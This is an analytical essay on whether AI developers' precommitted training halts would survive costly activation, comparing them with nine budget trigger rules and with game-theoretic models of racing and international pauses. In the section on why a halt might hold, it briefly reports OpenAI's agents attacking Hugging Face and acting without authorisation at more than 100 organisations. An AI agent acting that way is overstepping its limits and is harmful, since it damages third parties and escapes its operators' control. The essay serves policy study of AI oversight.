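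The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A company that has not met them may not sell the system in the EU, so they work partly like an if-then commitment. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The law moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety rules already cover.

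The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That reason was genuine, but the failure was on the rule-makers' side, because the EU's own standards bodies were responsible for writing the standards. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

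## Would a precommitted AI halt survive its first expensive activation?

A company would probably carry out a short halt if it had known the size beforehand, but it would probably shorten or redefine a long one, perhaps before it began. Nine fiscal rules followed a similar pattern the first time they required someone to lose money or the right to borrow.

| Rule and first activation | Loss due | Notice | First override | What remained |
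|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, 1986 | $11.7bn | Under three months from the law to the cuts | None for this cut; Congress eased the targets 19 months later | All of it |
| US spending caps, November 1990 | $395m of foreign aid | Almost none, because a drafting error caused the breach | After five months | None of it |
| First US PAYGO rule, fiscal 2001 | $10.5bn | The scorecard showed it coming | Before any order | None of it |
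| Medicare doctors' fees, 2002 | About 5% of fees | The formula dated from 1997 | Before the next cut, a year later | All of that year's cut |
| Stability and Growth Pact, 2003 | Formal notices to France and Germany, with deficit cuts of 1% and 0.8% of GDP | Five weeks for France, one for Germany | On the day of the vote | Promises to get below 3% by 2005 |
| Swedish pension balancing, 2010 | 3.3% off pensions | About a year | Before the cut began | About 1.7%, which tax cuts largely offset |
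| 2011 US trigger, January 2013 | $109.3bn | About 17 months | As the cuts fell due | $80.5bn |
| Spanish pension formula, 2014 | Rises limited to 0.25%, while prices were flat | The law passed in 2013 | After four years | All of it until 2018 |
| German debt brake, 2023 | €60bn of borrowing permission | None | Within weeks, when parliament suspended the limit for 2023 | All of it |

Four of the nine losses took effect in full, and three of those were modest. One of the three was the first Gramm-Rudman-Hollings cut, whose maximum size Congress had written into the act. The fourth, Germany's, was large, but a court imposed it.

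Long notice did not protect the cuts. American legislators had about 17 months to prepare for the 2013 cuts and Swedish parties had about a year, and both used the time to reduce the loss. A trigger that survived its first activation could also fail later. Congress cancelled the next Gramm-Rudman-Hollings sequester and blocked every later cut to doctors' fees, and Spain dropped its formula once inflation made it expensive.

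Applying this record to AI is an inference, because no company has yet faced a written rule that required it to stop work for months. The nearest case, OpenAI's Critical threshold in August 2026, required safeguards, and managers decided what to stop. Recent work on AI restraint has looked for precedents in international agreements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) starts from nuclear arms control, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Paris climate agreement, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys a similar set of treaties. Budgets offer many more examples of a scheduled loss reaching its date, but a legislature that cuts spending, unlike an AI company that halts, has no competitor waiting to overtake it.

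### Why a halt might not last

A halt would immediately cost a few firms a great deal, while the people it protected might never learn what it had prevented. Air travellers, who had far less at stake, won relief from the 2013 sequester within a week. AI companies would not need to lobby a legislature, because they write their own rules. They also answer to shareholders. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before it announced its delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Suppliers would lose business too. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with the calls to slow down, and UA.News points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

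Investors may object less than this suggests. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although a major share index added the company that day and a broker began recommending it. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down suits the labs because each new model costs far more than the last, and investors can more easily see a path to profit if spending slows. If he is right, a halt would be easier for companies to keep, but the stops of 2026 would be weaker evidence that they will accept a real loss.

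Rivals are a harder problem. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Let *n* be the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, both firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing if:

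yearly risk from racing ≥ (1 − *g*) × *n*

If profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the risk from racing has to be at least about 10% a year. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so two firms that expect each other to race may do so even though both would earn more by slowing down. At high risk, only pacing is stable. The model counts only lost profits, so managers who also cared about everyone else would slow down sooner. But hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices, and AI companies do keep unreleased models.

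A company that stops does not lose its lead immediately. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted completely, because the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances and has less to learn as it closes the gap. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, and competing American companies probably resemble this faster follower. A company with a six-month lead could therefore stay in front through a six-week halt but not a six-month one. Amodei puts the actual lead at a few months, which leaves less time for a halt.

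A company could also dispute whether it had crossed the threshold. In August 1986 CBO's and OMB's estimates of the next deficit differed by $14 billion, but the two agencies agreed on what a deficit was. With AI, the tests themselves are in doubt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold.

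Some thresholds also depend on what other companies' models can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Meta's model could therefore stay below the threshold if a rival's model were equally dangerous. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, describes a related dispute in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and Anthropic had to disable them for everyone. Anthropic pointed out that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue. Any company with close rivals could make the same complaint about a halt.

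The best reply to a dispute about the tests is to count doubt as a breach, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. A rule can require this in advance, so that a company that wants to continue gains less by disputing the tests.

A company can amend its own halt rule with only its board's approval, whereas Congress needed both houses and the president's signature to loosen its deficit targets. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause before it was ever triggered. Many companies had promised little to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on whether they would stop development if their safeguards fell short. The best four, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Publishing a rule makes breaking it more embarrassing, but Anthropic expected criticism in February and went ahead anyway.

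### Why a halt might hold

Few legislators personally suffer from a deficit, but a dangerous AI model can harm the company that built it, and its managers may see the danger themselves. Since its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Managers who have had to give those warnings need less persuading to halt work. But they gave them after the harm had occurred, and a threshold is supposed to halt work before then. If a model crosses the next threshold in a year without such incidents, managers will have only test results to persuade them.

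A company can also make a halt narrow and short. Anthropic's delay applies to pre-training its next model, and Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. The Swedish pension rule lasted partly because the loss was small and temporary. But a narrow halt protects people less. When Congress ended the air traffic furloughs in 2013, it moved the cut to another account and left the total unchanged. A company could likewise stop one training run and give its researchers and chips to another.

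The public seems to favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 urging the US government to support international work on slowing the frontier. But answering a poll takes little effort, and firms that would lose a lot from a halt are more likely to campaign against it than people who would benefit a little are to campaign for it. Staff are also divided. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems, a view that Amodei has rejected.

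The companies did stop work more than once in 2026. In September the heads of the largest laboratories also endorsed a slower pace even at a cost, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The endorsement is weak evidence, since legislators have also found it easy to vote for a trigger before they had to bear its consequences. The stops are better evidence, but managers chose when most of them began and ended, and they were closer in size to the 1986 sequester than to the 1990 one. Anthropic will face a harder choice in January 2027 if its security work is unfinished, because it would have to extend a delay that rivals have had two months to exploit.

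### Six remedies and their record in budgets

Outside certifiers have a mixed record. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down Congress's first choice of certifier, and OMB and the European Commission have been close to the politicians they were supposed to constrain. Germany's Constitutional Court did impose a large loss. It had no budget of its own at stake, and its ruling took effect without anyone else's cooperation.

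An AI evaluator would need the same independence and power. METR and Redwood Research had no power to keep OpenAI's training paused in September. The regulator Amodei proposes would have that power, and government agencies or licensed organisations would do the testing. Finke describes a more physical version from the research literature, in which countries would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop development by withholding them. The country that had to stop would then have no say in the decision.

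Small automatic cuts have usually survived, but the larger ones that followed often have not. Sweden's damped formula now spreads a large loss over several years. A halt could likewise start at a few weeks and lengthen automatically until the company had its safeguards ready.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step of this kind. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), so Anthropic still has to decide which models do. Safety work may continue during the wait. Amodei expects the period to lengthen over time and compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

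Senators refused in five open votes to suspend the budget rules, yet let a defence law erase a PAYGO balance. Requiring a separate recorded vote can therefore stop an override that few members want to defend, but not one that nearly everyone wants, as the House's 366 to 19 vote in 2002 showed.

It also matters whether a vote is needed to start the cuts or to stop them. In the autumn of 1986, cuts needed a vote to go ahead, and members of Congress found other savings instead. A company's rule should therefore require a vote to end a halt, not to begin one. If Anthropic published changes to its policy a month before they took effect, instead of by the day they took effect, staff, investors and regulators would have time to object.

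*Conditions for restarting.* Sweden's formula sets when pensions start to recover, whereas the EU's pandemic escape clause had no fixed test for when it would end and lasted almost four years. OpenAI and Anthropic have likewise left it to their managers to judge when to restart.

Treaties offer little help in deciding when a halt should end, because none that Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. He wants a condition to reflect the real level of risk and be easy to verify, but notes that these aims usually conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect nobody to renew the halt can use it to prepare to speed up. He recommends a fixed period followed by conditions set by a new organisation founded at the start.

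Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed a different kind of condition. They want to limit how far AI may surpass people, and to raise that limit in steps. A company would have to show that its safeguards work before each step. The first check would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. That leaves companies room to adjust the figure, much as Congress adjusted its deficit estimates.

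Placing matching duties on rivals may not be enough to keep an AI halt in place. The threat of equal losses did not bring the American parties to agreement in 2011, and the EU spared France and Germany in 2003 even though its limits applied equally to all members. The five Swedish parties did better by settling their pension dispute together.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would have all developers pause when one of them finds sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model. Competition law may stand in the way, because an agreement among rivals to slow down can look like a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. OpenAI also wants common standards so that firms that take longer over safety do not lose out, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Amodei argues that only a law can make every company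 comply. Either common standards or a law would remove a company's best excuse for resuming early, which is competition from rivals, at least those in the same country.

The escape clauses in a precommitted halt could have end dates. The American label for war spending had no ceiling or end date, while the EU's defence clause has both. Governments often move such dates, as the Swiss parliament did with its repayment deadline, but moving a date at least takes a new decision. The clauses about competitors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have no end date. A stricter version might let a company resume for three months because a rival was close behind, then require it to stop again unless it could show that the rival still lacked safeguards.

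Finke would also let countries leave an agreement in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He chose four months because no one had built a frontier data centre in less time, so the remaining members would have time to respond if an outsider caught up.

### Can competing states keep a pause?

Advocates of conditional pauses prefer them to an immediate ban partly because nobody has to give up work already under way. Many people who would oppose a ban can accept stopping a system once tests show it is dangerous. This makes a conditional pause easier to adopt, but governments have also adopted budget triggers easily and then failed to keep them.

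Amir takes the conditional version seriously but thinks competition between states defeats it. Each government would have to slow down without knowing whether its rival had too, and he argues that inspectors cannot examine a model as they would a nuclear facility. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of Washington restricting exports of advanced chips. Amir would settle for rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines.

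Roussel and colleagues dispute the assumption that racing always serves a state's interest. In their model of two states, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If leaders think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, each does better by pausing whatever the other does. If they fear it less and the states are nearly level, both race. In between, both prefer a joint pause, but only if they trust each other to keep it. In another possible case, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues concede that there is limited room for a pause today but argue that rising concern is creating more. Their paper has not been peer reviewed.

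Even a pause that both states want may become harder to keep. In Gan's model, the United States and China could each secretly resume development, so each monitors the other to deter cheating. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, which lets a state that cheats reach the frozen frontier sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Both sides therefore have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating.

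| Gan's example | Months that cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 0 |

Gan assumed the national payoffs and took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the months are illustrative and the direction of the result matters more. Budget overrides also became harder to refuse when a formula let missed savings accumulate, as Medicare's formula for paying doctors did.

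Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the two countries would pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of Gan's cases. The plan relies on inspectors who count chips and audit data centres, which partly answers Amir, since chips are easier to find than algorithms. But Finke notes that models would keep improving under a limit on computing power, through better data and algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better than waiting for an international agreement.

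Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how a state can make such promises believable. They focus on an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but a promise to halt development faces similar difficulties. One method is to "tie hands" by promising publicly, so that breaking the promise damages the government's reputation. They give two reasons this may fail with AI. The gains from breaking the promise could be so large that an ordinary loss of reputation would not deter a government that wanted them. Governments also change, and leaders may want different things once they have more power. Germany's Christian Democrats similarly changed their position on borrowing within sixteen months of their court victory.

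Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make breaking the promise very difficult or impossible, not just embarrassing. They think credible restraint is hard to achieve if other countries are certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power on its own. It is more feasible if those countries are unsure, because the promise then only has to make them confident enough not to attack first.
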